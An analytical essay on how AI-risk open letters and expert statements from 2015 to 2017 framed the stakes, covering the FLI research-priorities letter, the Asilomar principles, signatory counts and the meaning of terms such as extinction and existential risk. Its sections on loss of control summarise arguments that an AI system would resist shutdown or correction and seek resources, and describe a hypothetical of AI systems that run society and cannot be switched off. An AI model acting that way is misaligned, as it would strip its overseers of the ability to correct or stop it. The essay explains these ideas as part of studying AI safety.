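# How AI risk open letters and expert statements framed the stakes, 2015 to 2024

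## The five texts and the words they use for the stakes

Between 2015 and 2024, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company executives and campaigners signed short public texts about how the technology could help or harm humanity. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build leading AI systems. Newspapers covered several of the texts within days, and some governments may have used them. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, claims in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, drew on one series of statements when they made policy. Zhang helped convene that series, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its influence.

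The texts describe quite different risks. One uses the word "pitfalls", another refers to extinction, and a third refers to losing control of civilization. None defines its term for the worst outcome.

### The texts and their organisers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised three of the five texts: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) and *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI is a think tank founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* names the people behind it as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicist Max Tegmark and three other academics, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to GeekWire.

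The fourth text is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks. CAIS does research, builds the field of AI safety and campaigns to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from AI.

The last entry is three documents from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Zhang, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its statement appeared in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). A meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where a red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never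 be allowed to have. A meeting in Venice produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

| Text | Release | Organiser | Length | Signatories (date of count) | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | FLI | About 450 words | Over 70 (11 January 2015); 11,251 (September 2026) | More research on making AI systems robust and beneficial |
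| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | FLI | 23 principles, nearly all one sentence long | Over 800 (January 2017); 5,720 (April 2026) | That AI development follow principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues |
| Pause letter | Dated 22 March 2023; in the press by 29 March | FLI | About 590 words | Over 1,100 (29 March 2023); 31,810 (August 2026) | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time; a government moratorium if the pause cannot come quickly |
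| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | 22 words | Hundreds (30 May 2023) | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority |
| Dialogues statements | 31 October 2023; March 2024; September 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | About 500, 600 and 1,200 words | 20, 25 and 33 (series website, after July 2025) | Ditchley Park: registration and audits of advanced models. Beijing: five red lines. Venice: emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, research on verification |

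FLI's own pages show later dates for two of the texts than the ones given here. The page for the research-priorities letter shows 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015) announced the letter on FLI's site on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The page for the Asilomar principles shows 11 August 2017, but the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) invited readers on 2 February to join the thousands who had already signed.

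The numbers of signatories are less comparable than they look. FLI has kept collecting names for years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatories to the research-priorities letter on the day of release, and the letter had more than 150 times as many by 2026. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names under the pause letter in the first days of press coverage, a small fraction of the later total. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact before accepting them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which gives no total. The Los Angeles Times (2023) wrote of hundreds, and Digitalrosh's *Statement on AI Risk* has a second-hand figure of more than 350. A small group that met behind closed doors signed the Dialogues statements. The 33 names from Venice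 and the 31,810 under the pause letter are therefore very weak evidence of which text had more support among experts.

### What the terms mean

*Extinction* is the death of all human beings. If a few thousand people live through a disaster, humanity is not extinct, even if their prospects are bleak.

*Existential risk* is a wider notion than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* used the term for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both parts of the definition but specified that the potential is for desirable development. It then sorted the possible outcomes into four classes. In the first, humanity dies out early. In the other three, humanity survives at first but either stagnates and never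 reaches the level of technology open to it, reaches that level in a form so flawed that little of value comes of it, or reaches it in good shape and is later ruined.

Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines. On his definition, a future in which AI systems replaced every human being and then flourished might not count as an existential catastrophe. Defining an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, avoids this problem.

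A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death or the collapse of social order, from which humanity could still recover. Many writers use "catastrophic" more loosely to include extinction. The stricter use is worth keeping because the possibility of recovery distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that shape what happens to them. It differs from misuse, in which a system follows the instructions of someone who wants to do harm.

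*Present harms* are harms that AI systems already cause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation, weapons, the concentration of economic power, and damage to workers and the environment. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave more concrete examples in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He described systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that make mistakes and are biased against women and people of colour.

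*Cosmic stakes* are the value of the very many lives that might exist over a long future, on Earth or in space. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses that value to argue that existential risks deserve priority, but a person can want to prevent extinction without accepting his argument.

The terms describe different aspects of a harm, so they can't be ranked on one scale from bad to worse. Extinction is about who survives, existential risk is about what remains possible afterwards, and loss of control is about who decides. "Present harms" refers to when a harm happens, whatever its size. One event can therefore fit several terms, or fit a milder-sounding term but not another that seems to include it. Three invented cases illustrate this.

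In the first case, someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, releases it, and everyone dies. This is an existential catastrophe by definition, because humanity goes extinct. People never lose control of the AI system, since it does what its user asks. The event also isn't a catastrophe in the strict sense, because nobody is left to recover from it.

People could also survive forever under AI systems that run the economy, the courts and the power grid, and that no one can correct, overrule or switch off. Humanity would have completely lost control without going extinct, and possibly without a single death. Whether this outcome is existential depends on how people live. Humanity would plainly have lost most of its potential if the machines kept people poor and closely watched. The answer is much less clear if people were healthy, prosperous and free in daily life. One could argue that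 a species unable to choose its own future has already lost what mattered most about that future, or that a good life under a guardian is no drastic loss. Bostrom's definition does not settle the dispute, because deciding what counts as lost potential requires a judgement about which futures are worth having.

The third case is a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. No past war or epidemic killed as many, but the Black Death probably killed a larger share of the people then alive, and the survivors' descendants rebuilt. The pandemic would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it is not extinction and involves no loss of control over AI. It would be existential only if humanity could never recover from the breakdown that followed. Bostrom's 2002 paper likewise does not count the two world wars and the great plagues as existential, because they did not decide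 the long-term fate of the species.

Readers who take "existential" or "catastrophic" to mean "everyone dies" will misread texts that use "existential" for the second case or "catastrophic" for the third.

Three terms about AI itself also recur. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. In its answers about the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute used a slightly higher standard, the level of the best humans. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend.

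### What a signature shows

The people who signed a text did not necessarily choose its words, and often had not seen an earlier version. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. According to FLI, the other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". The letter's choice of one phrase over another is therefore evidence about FLI and its advisers, but shows only that the other signatories found the phrase acceptable.

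Signing any of the five texts does not formally commit a person to anything. The texts contain recommendations, calls for action and proposals, mostly addressed to laboratories, governments and funders, with no binding pledge for signatories and no enforcement procedure. A signature shows that the person thought the text broadly right and was willing to say so in public, which is meaningful evidence of support, particularly from people with a reputation or a business to lose. It does not show which part of the text moved them to sign, how likely they think the danger is, or what they would have written themselves.

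Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the Asilomar principles but did not fear an imminent superintelligence. One of the principles advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), he agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But he added that "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought that idea distracted from nearer problems, and he was far more worried about job loss and about terrorists who might use AI to kill.

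A long list of points makes the inference weaker still. FLI kept a principle only if at least 90% of the people at the Asilomar conference supported it, so up to a tenth of them could have opposed each one. With 23 principles, it is arithmetically possible that every person there rejected at least one. Dissent was probably concentrated in fewer people, but the threshold alone doesn't establish that anyone agreed with the whole list. The extinction statement has the opposite weakness because it is so short. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so two people who disagree about all three can both sign it in good faith.

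Signing a text also does not mean endorsing the material published with it. The Future of Life Institute published answers to common questions about the pause letter, with a warning that they did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The institute also acknowledged that some signatories agreed with the letter only in part, and that some names were false because the letter had leaked before its planned release and people had maliciously added others to the list. Similarly, the signatories of the extinction statement did not sign its press release, in which Hendrycks compares AI researchers to the nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb.

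Signatures on the Dialogues statements are somewhat better evidence. Participants in Venice spent the first half of the event working on the statement, so many of them had a chance to object. The lists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety show that eleven people signed all three statements, which suggests lasting agreement more than a favour to a colleague. But two of them, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, run the Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings. The statements also had to be acceptable to scientists from rival powers after a few days together, so they probably leave out whatever the scientists could not agree on.

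A missing name is weaker evidence than a signature, because someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, had an employer who objected, or never received the request. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed the research-priorities letter. Eight years later, the Center for AI Safety pointed out that leaders from Meta, formerly Facebook, had not signed the extinction statement. Readers cannot tell from the lists alone whether anyone at the company had changed their mind, because the first text asked for research, and a person can support that without believing that AI might kill everyone.

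## Benefits and pitfalls in the 2015 research-priorities letter

The research-priorities letter is the earliest and least alarming of the five texts. FLI released it on 11 January 2015, six days after a private conference in Puerto Rico ended. Its four paragraphs cover the progress of AI, the good that could come of it and the research that would help. The letter does not warn that machines might destroy humanity, although several news outlets reported it that way. Loss of control and superintelligence appear only in a longer attached paper.

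### The four paragraphs

The letter's first paragraph is a short history of the field. For about twenty years, AI researchers had concentrated on intelligent agents, systems that perceive an environment and act in it. The text on the Future of Life Institute's site defines intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". A machine can be intelligent in this sense without consciousness or human motives, so the definition keeps the vengeful robots of film out of the discussion. The paragraph ends with recent successes, including speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and machine translation.

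The letter's second paragraph sets out the stakes, starting with money. Once a technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot, which attracts more investment in research. The letter calls this a "virtuous cycle" and says AI's effect on society is likely to grow. Because everything civilization has to offer comes from human intelligence, it says, nobody can predict what people might achieve if AI magnified that intelligence. It gives two examples, saying that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". The double negative is much weaker than a forecast, but these are still the largest benefits the letter mentions.

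The letter then makes its only reference to anything bad, saying it is important to research how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not name any pitfalls or estimate how likely or how large they might be. Its stated reason for the research is "the great potential of AI", so the loss the sentence brings to mind is the loss of the benefits. The word "pitfall" is also mild, because it suggests a hazard that a careful traveller can avoid on the way to somewhere worth going.

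AI researchers had worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and the letter's third paragraph recommends that they also work with economists, lawyers and philosophers on making AI good for society. It says that increasingly capable systems should be "robust and beneficial", the letter's key phrase, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The fourth paragraph describes this research as important and timely, and as something people can start today.

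The letter's four paragraphs do not contain the words "risk", "danger", "harm", "threat", "safety", "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". "Control" appears once, in "control theory", a branch of engineering. "Research" appears thirteen times, "benefit" and "beneficial" a total of six times, and "pitfalls" once. A reader could not tell from these paragraphs alone whether the drafters were worried about software bugs, unemployment or the end of humanity.

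### What "robust and beneficial" means

The attached paper has the same title as the letter. The Future of Life Institute posted it in January 2015, and later that year Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it under their names in *AI Magazine*. They define the two adjectives more carefully than the letter does. AI is beneficial if it is good for society, and it is robust if "the benefits are guaranteed". They then divide robustness into four problems:

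- Verification is proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified. The authors' informal version is "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity is making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do things nobody wanted. "Did I build the right system?"
- Security is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control is keeping the ability to intervene after the system has started to run. "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

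The difference between the first two problems explains why "do what we want" is a harder demand than it looks. A proof about an AI system has a standard form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still do damage in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when engineers prove that a car will always stop in time on a dry road and then it rains. Or the requirements ψ may be wrong, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark illustrate with an example from a textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when it should have been told to keep the floor clean, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again.

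No proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. Russell considered this problem the most convincing reason to worry about advanced AI. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he described people building a system that is extremely good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal. He borrowed Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them. The vacuum cleaner fails in the same way, and is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe only because it is less powerful.

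The sentence about AI doing what we want is therefore broad enough to be read in different ways. An engineer who has never thought about superintelligence can take it as a call for better testing, while someone who fears that AI might kill everyone can take it as a statement of the central problem.

"We" can also be read in more than one way. The attached paper raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists", and such a weapon does exactly what its user wants. The letter's sentence covers misuse only if "we" means humanity as a whole, but people want different things. When Quanta Magazine asked Russell about differences in human values, he called them "an intrinsic problem". He suggested that machines could refrain from acting where people's values conflict, but admitted that this might be difficult.

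### Loss of control in the attached paper

The first half of the paper covers short-term research on unemployment and inequality, lawsuits over self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and the four kinds of robustness. The second half is about systems that might one day "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". *Research Priorities* does not claim that such systems are likely, but argues that the chance is high enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It cites Ernest Rutherford as a caution against confident dismissal, because he called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

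Rutherford is a one-sided example, since experts have also predicted breakthroughs that never came. This does not refute the argument, which needs only a small probability. The argument's weakness is that it justifies only paying for some research. It would not justify slowing the development of AI, which neither the letter nor the paper proposes.

The second half ends with loss of control. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has reason to avoid being switched off or given other work, since either would stop it from completing the task. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says that such a system "would rationally avoid these changes". The system may also try to acquire information, resources and freedom of action, because these are useful for many tasks. This reasoning does not assume malice or a will to live. The paper recommends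 work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction or shutdown, and on goals of limited scope, which give a machine less reason to gather resources.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" keeps some distance from these ideas. It introduces both subgoals with "It has been argued" and leaves the most dramatic possibilities to two quotations. The first is from a panel on the long-term future of AI, held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a rapid and sustained process of self-improvement by machines, but still thought more research worthwhile. The second is from Stanford University's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, whose planners wanted to examine the concern that "we could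 one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that would "threaten humanity". The planners asked whether such outcomes were possible.

That quotation is the closest the letter or the paper comes to mentioning extinction. The word "extinction" appears in neither, and "existential" does not appear in the paper's main text.

The paper changed during 2015, so the published text is not an exact record of what the first signatories could read. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, an early news report, quotes a sentence about how liability for autonomous weapons should "be distributed", whereas the published version is about how liability can stay with "specific human actors". The passage on loss of control was there in some form from the start, however. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), published the day after the release,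 mentions the prospect of losing control of AI systems that no longer align with human wishes.

The letter was easier to sign because it left this subject out. Signatories endorsed research on robust and beneficial AI and accepted that the attached paper contained "many examples" of it, but they did not have to believe in every example. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, could therefore sign alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence.

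The attachment also gave the subject some standing. A paper in the AAAI's magazine cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the reports of Yudkowsky's institute alongside ordinary work on software verification. This reading of the effects is an inference, because none of the drafters' accounts of the letter mentions a decision about what to put where.

### Why the drafters wrote about benefits

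The drafters could have used stronger words, as two of them already had. In *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 opinion piece in The Independent, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek praised the potential benefits of AI in nearly the same words as the letter. They then wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They added that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

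The letter kept the opinion piece's praise of AI but dropped its warning. The opinion piece ends with a call to reap the benefits and avoid "the risks", which became "potential pitfalls" in the letter. The letter also left out war, which the opinion piece had listed with disease and poverty among the evils that AI might help end. The difference in audience explains these changes better than any loss of concern by Russell and Tegmark, since Russell was still talking about "the biggest event in human history" in March 2015. The opinion piece was for newspaper readers, while the letter needed the signatures of people who built AI for a living.

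FLI had gathered many of those people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the purpose was to find research directions that would maximize the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls", which is almost the letter's own phrase. The organising committee included Russell, Selman, Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind. (The page about the conference has an October 2015 date too, so the late dates probably come from changes to FLI's website.)

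The organisers admitted no journalists to the meeting and promised that nobody's statements would be shared without permission, explaining that they wanted "candid and constructive discussions". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that about 70 researchers came and that FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling the press.

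Superintelligence was only one of four themes in the programme, alongside economics, law and the prospect of human-level AI. The organisers asked participants to hold questions about what superintelligent machines would do until a three-hour session on the Sunday, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke. The letter's sentence about AI systems doing what we want closely resembles a question in the programme, "How can we ensure that autonomous systems do what we want?" That question was in the session on law and ethics, next to one about lawsuits against the makers of self-driving cars.

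Tegmark explained the strategy in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that the goal in Puerto Rico was "to shift the AI-safety conversation from worrying to working", as quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. He wanted researchers to stop bickering about how worried to be and to agree on projects that could begin immediately. This fits the letter well, since its last sentence is about research that people can pursue today. But Tegmark was describing the conference, not the letter's wording, and he wrote after the approach had succeeded. The book also has a chapter called "Our Cosmic Endowment", according to Penguin's contents list, while the letter has nothing about the far future.

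Others involved emphasized different aims. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told Popular Science that the aim was to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Selman, who contributed to both documents, said the letter was meant to calm public hysteria and draw attention to nearer concerns. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attended the conference. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he described human-level AI as potentially the riskiest invention in history, but said most experts thought it was at least decades away. He presented the letter as the work of people who believed AI would change the world for the better if they planned carefully. All three accounts are consistent with a wish to win over mainstream researchers, though only Selman treated superintelligence as a distraction.

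The list of names seems to reflect the same wish. An editor's note in *AI Magazine*, which printed the Future of Life Institute's letter, says the names appear in the order in which people signed. Russell is first, followed by the president of the AAAI and the two chairs of its panel on the long-term future. Almost all of the first 35 signatories work on AI. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. The names are divided so neatly by profession that someone probably arranged them or collected them group by group.

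It is less clear who wrote what. Quanta Magazine reported that Russell drafted the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that the letter was based on the attached paper, and they credit János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who worked with FLI, with major input to the paper's first version. These accounts could both be true if Russell shortened a shared document, much of which reappears almost word for word in the letter. A participant's note from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) describes the letter as having circulated at the conference, so some version existed before the participants left. None of these sources shows how much the text changed at the conference, whether anyone argued for a stronger word than "pitfalls", or whether the sceptics would have refused to sign a letter that used one. The promise of confidentiality covered the conversations that would answer those questions.

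### How the letter became a warning

The headline of Nick Statt's article for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), left little room for benefits. Statt began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he placed decades away, and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, is wrong on both points, because the signatories made no pledge and asked for more research. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) went further, with a full headline that gave the deal's purpose as "to keep AI from ending humanity", above a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films.

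The letter named no danger, but Hawking and Musk had both done so recently, and press coverage repeated their warnings. The BBC included Hawking's remark from December 2014 that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, summarised the letter fairly accurately for The Independent, but also recalled that Musk had compared AI to "summoning the demon". The letter's vagueness made it easy to sign, but also made it easy for a reader of either article to think that hundreds of scientists had just endorsed these remarks.

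Some reporters were more careful. CIO covered the attached paper's questions about weapons, liability and verification at length, though its subheading still referred to AI "developing beyond human control". AFP listed self-driving cars and indiscriminate weapons alongside loss of control, but attributed all these concerns to the letter, which mentions none of them.

Reporters had some justification for mentioning superintelligence, since the attached paper discusses it and FLI was open about its interest. Even the University of Washington's calm announcement, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), described the institute as focused on potential risks from human-level AI. Reporters could fairly say that the organisers worried about such machines, but not that everyone who signed did.

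Selman objected to the coverage. Popular Science quoted him as saying that AI taking over humanity was one angle to worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach a high-level goal by means their designers never expected, and he thought the danger of runaway self-improvement was a question for "a few people" to define. His reason was that many problems grow harder so quickly that even vastly greater computing resources bring only small gains. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published the attached paper, they included a reply to people who had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They do not name those people, but headlines about reining in research probably contributed to that impression.

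Popular Science took the researchers' side and accused journalists of lying about a "pretty bloodless" document. Within days of the letter's release, Musk announced his $10 million for research, which FLI would distribute, and said in a video, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." A collapse with no recovery is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if some people survive. The magazine soon added an update conceding that it had either underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence or underestimated how panicked Musk was.

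## Catastrophic and existential risk in the 2017 Asilomar principles

The research-priorities letter didn't specify what the "pitfalls" of AI were. The Asilomar AI principles, which FLI organised two years later, are the first of the five texts to mention "catastrophic or existential risks", though they do so only once, in the twenty-first of 23 principles. The list also covers data privacy, court decisions and the sharing of wealth, and it doesn't rank these subjects.

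The principles came out of a conference in early January 2017 at Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, California, where scientists had agreed on a set of values for biotechnology in 1975. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes the conference as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Recipients of FLI research grants discussed their projects for two days, and then a wider group, including specialists in existential risk, debated the future of AI for two and a half more. All three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

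### The three groups of principles

The first five principles, under the heading "Research Issues", concern funding, contact with policymakers and cooperation between developers. The next thirteen, "Ethics and Values", cover subjects including safety, explanations for harm, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, "Longer-term Issues", contain nearly everything in the list about very large stakes.

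The Asilomar principles open with a two-sentence preamble that describes only benefits. According to the preamble, AI has already given people useful tools, and developing it under the principles will bring "amazing opportunities" in "the decades and centuries ahead". The 2015 letter included no such time frame. The principles give one only for the benefits and do not date any of the dangers.

Two principles in the middle group are about control. Principle 16 is about keeping control of AI systems, and states that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Under principle 17, the power that people gain by controlling very advanced AI should improve the "social and civic processes" of a healthy society, not subvert them. A dictator with an obedient AI system could satisfy principle 16 while violating principle 17.

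Nearly all the principles use the word "should". Only principles 13 (on personal data and liberty), 21 (on risks) and 22 (on self-improving systems) use "must". The difference may be accidental, but it is one of the few signs in the text that some points matter more than others.

### Principles 19 to 23

Principle 19 states that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It does not predict how capable AI will become, so a person who doubts that machines will ever match people can still accept it, as long as they don't treat that doubt as a certainty when they make plans.

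Signatories supported the capability caution principle for different reasons. In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared the principle to cryptography, where designers prepare for the worst case. He thought people should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape". A blog post, *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, makes the same case with the example of a new explosive, which a sensible tester watches from as far away as possible. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported the principle because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become.

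Yampolskiy's argument works only if preparing for the worst has few downsides. Weld evidently believed the downsides could be large, since he thought the principle drew attention from nearer problems. The argument also goes beyond the text of the principle, which advises against strong assumptions about upper limits. Assuming that AI will become maximally capable is itself such an assumption.

Principle 20 has the grandest language in the list. It states that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". The history of life is far longer than human history, but "change" could mean either a disaster or a triumph. Banavar expected AI and people together to help solve problems in health, education and the environment. Yampolskiy said it was "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level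 AI, which is hard to reconcile with "commensurate", since that word implies that preparation can be excessive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) that the principle would fit any technology that transforms society, including the steam engine and fire. The pause letter later reused the principle's sentence about profound change.

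The Asilomar principles address the worst outcomes in Principle 21, under which risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The "or" distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones. The word "extinction" does not appear in the list.

"Expected impact" normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so a 1% chance of killing everyone had an expected impact of 75 million deaths, compared with 1,000 for an accident certain to kill 1,000 people. By this reasoning, even someone who thinks extinction is improbable can agree that it deserves much more planning than the accident. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Selman, who had played down the danger of an AI takeover in 2015, called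 the principle "very reasonable". He was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero, and thought that some AI scientists should take it seriously even at a low probability.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, feared that very large stakes would "break the formula every time" (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). He gave the example of a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%. His example doesn't quite show this, because the expected impact is 75 deaths if only people alive in 2017 count, which would hardly distort anyone's priorities. The product of probability and severity becomes overwhelming only if the impact includes the many people who might live in the future, and the principle doesn't specify whether it does. Lin's stronger objection was that "commensurate" could refer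 to the probability of a harm, its severity or the product of both, and that these could lead to different conclusions.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered expected impact the wrong measure even if everyone agreed on how to calculate it. He thought the attention a risk gets should depend on how much good that attention does. Suppose one risk has an expected impact of 1,000 deaths and a year's work would reduce it by 1%, while another has an expected impact of 100 deaths and the same work would halve it. Working on the smaller risk would save 50 lives rather than 10, but Principle 21 gives priority to the larger one. Soares also complained that the principle "quickly mentions" existential risk without giving the notion any content. His own version referred to "enormous global accident risks" from mishandled machines and called for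 "extraordinary care".

Weld endorsed this principle with the same unease he had about principle 19, because he thought it implied that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. The principle does not literally imply this, because it calls for planning in proportion to expected impact, and a risk with no probability has no expected impact. But the word "especially" suggests that such risks are real enough to deserve special mention, so Weld's reading is natural.

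Principle 22 is narrower. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". It would cover both an AI system that redesigns itself to become more intelligent and one that spreads thousands of ordinary copies of itself. The principle does not forbid building either system or specify what the measures should be. It also gives no reason for strictness, leaving readers to infer that a system that improves fast enough might escape human control before anyone could react.

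Under the last principle, superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and be developed "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". A superintelligence that served only one government would violate this principle even if nobody died and its owners never lost control of it. Lin thought this might be the most ambitious principle, because people who lack a common set of values have to decide whose ethics to follow. The principle also allows superintelligence to be built if the conditions are right. The Future of Life Institute has since become stricter. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it.

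### What an unranked list gains and loses

People could sign the Asilomar principles for different reasons, without agreeing on which danger was greatest. Walsh said he took part in these discussions because of a military arms race already under way, with what he called "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Banavar considered it essential that people control the data they generate. Others cared most about superintelligence. Some signatories also connected different principles. Bengio, commenting on the principle of shared prosperity for the Future of Life Institute, argued that sharing the benefits of AI is central to safety because a violent and unequal society is more likely to misuse the technology.

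FLI seems to have wanted this breadth. Principle 1 calls for "beneficial intelligence", and when Gizmodo asked about the phrase's vagueness, Aguirre replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools, not just about making them stronger and faster.

The Asilomar principles offer no guidance for cases where two of them conflict. If a laboratory discovered a method that lets AI systems improve themselves much faster, Principle 4, which favours "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among developers, would suggest sharing it. Principle 22, which requires strict control of such systems, might mean keeping it secret. Most people would probably put safety first in this case, but they would be relying on their own judgement rather than the list.

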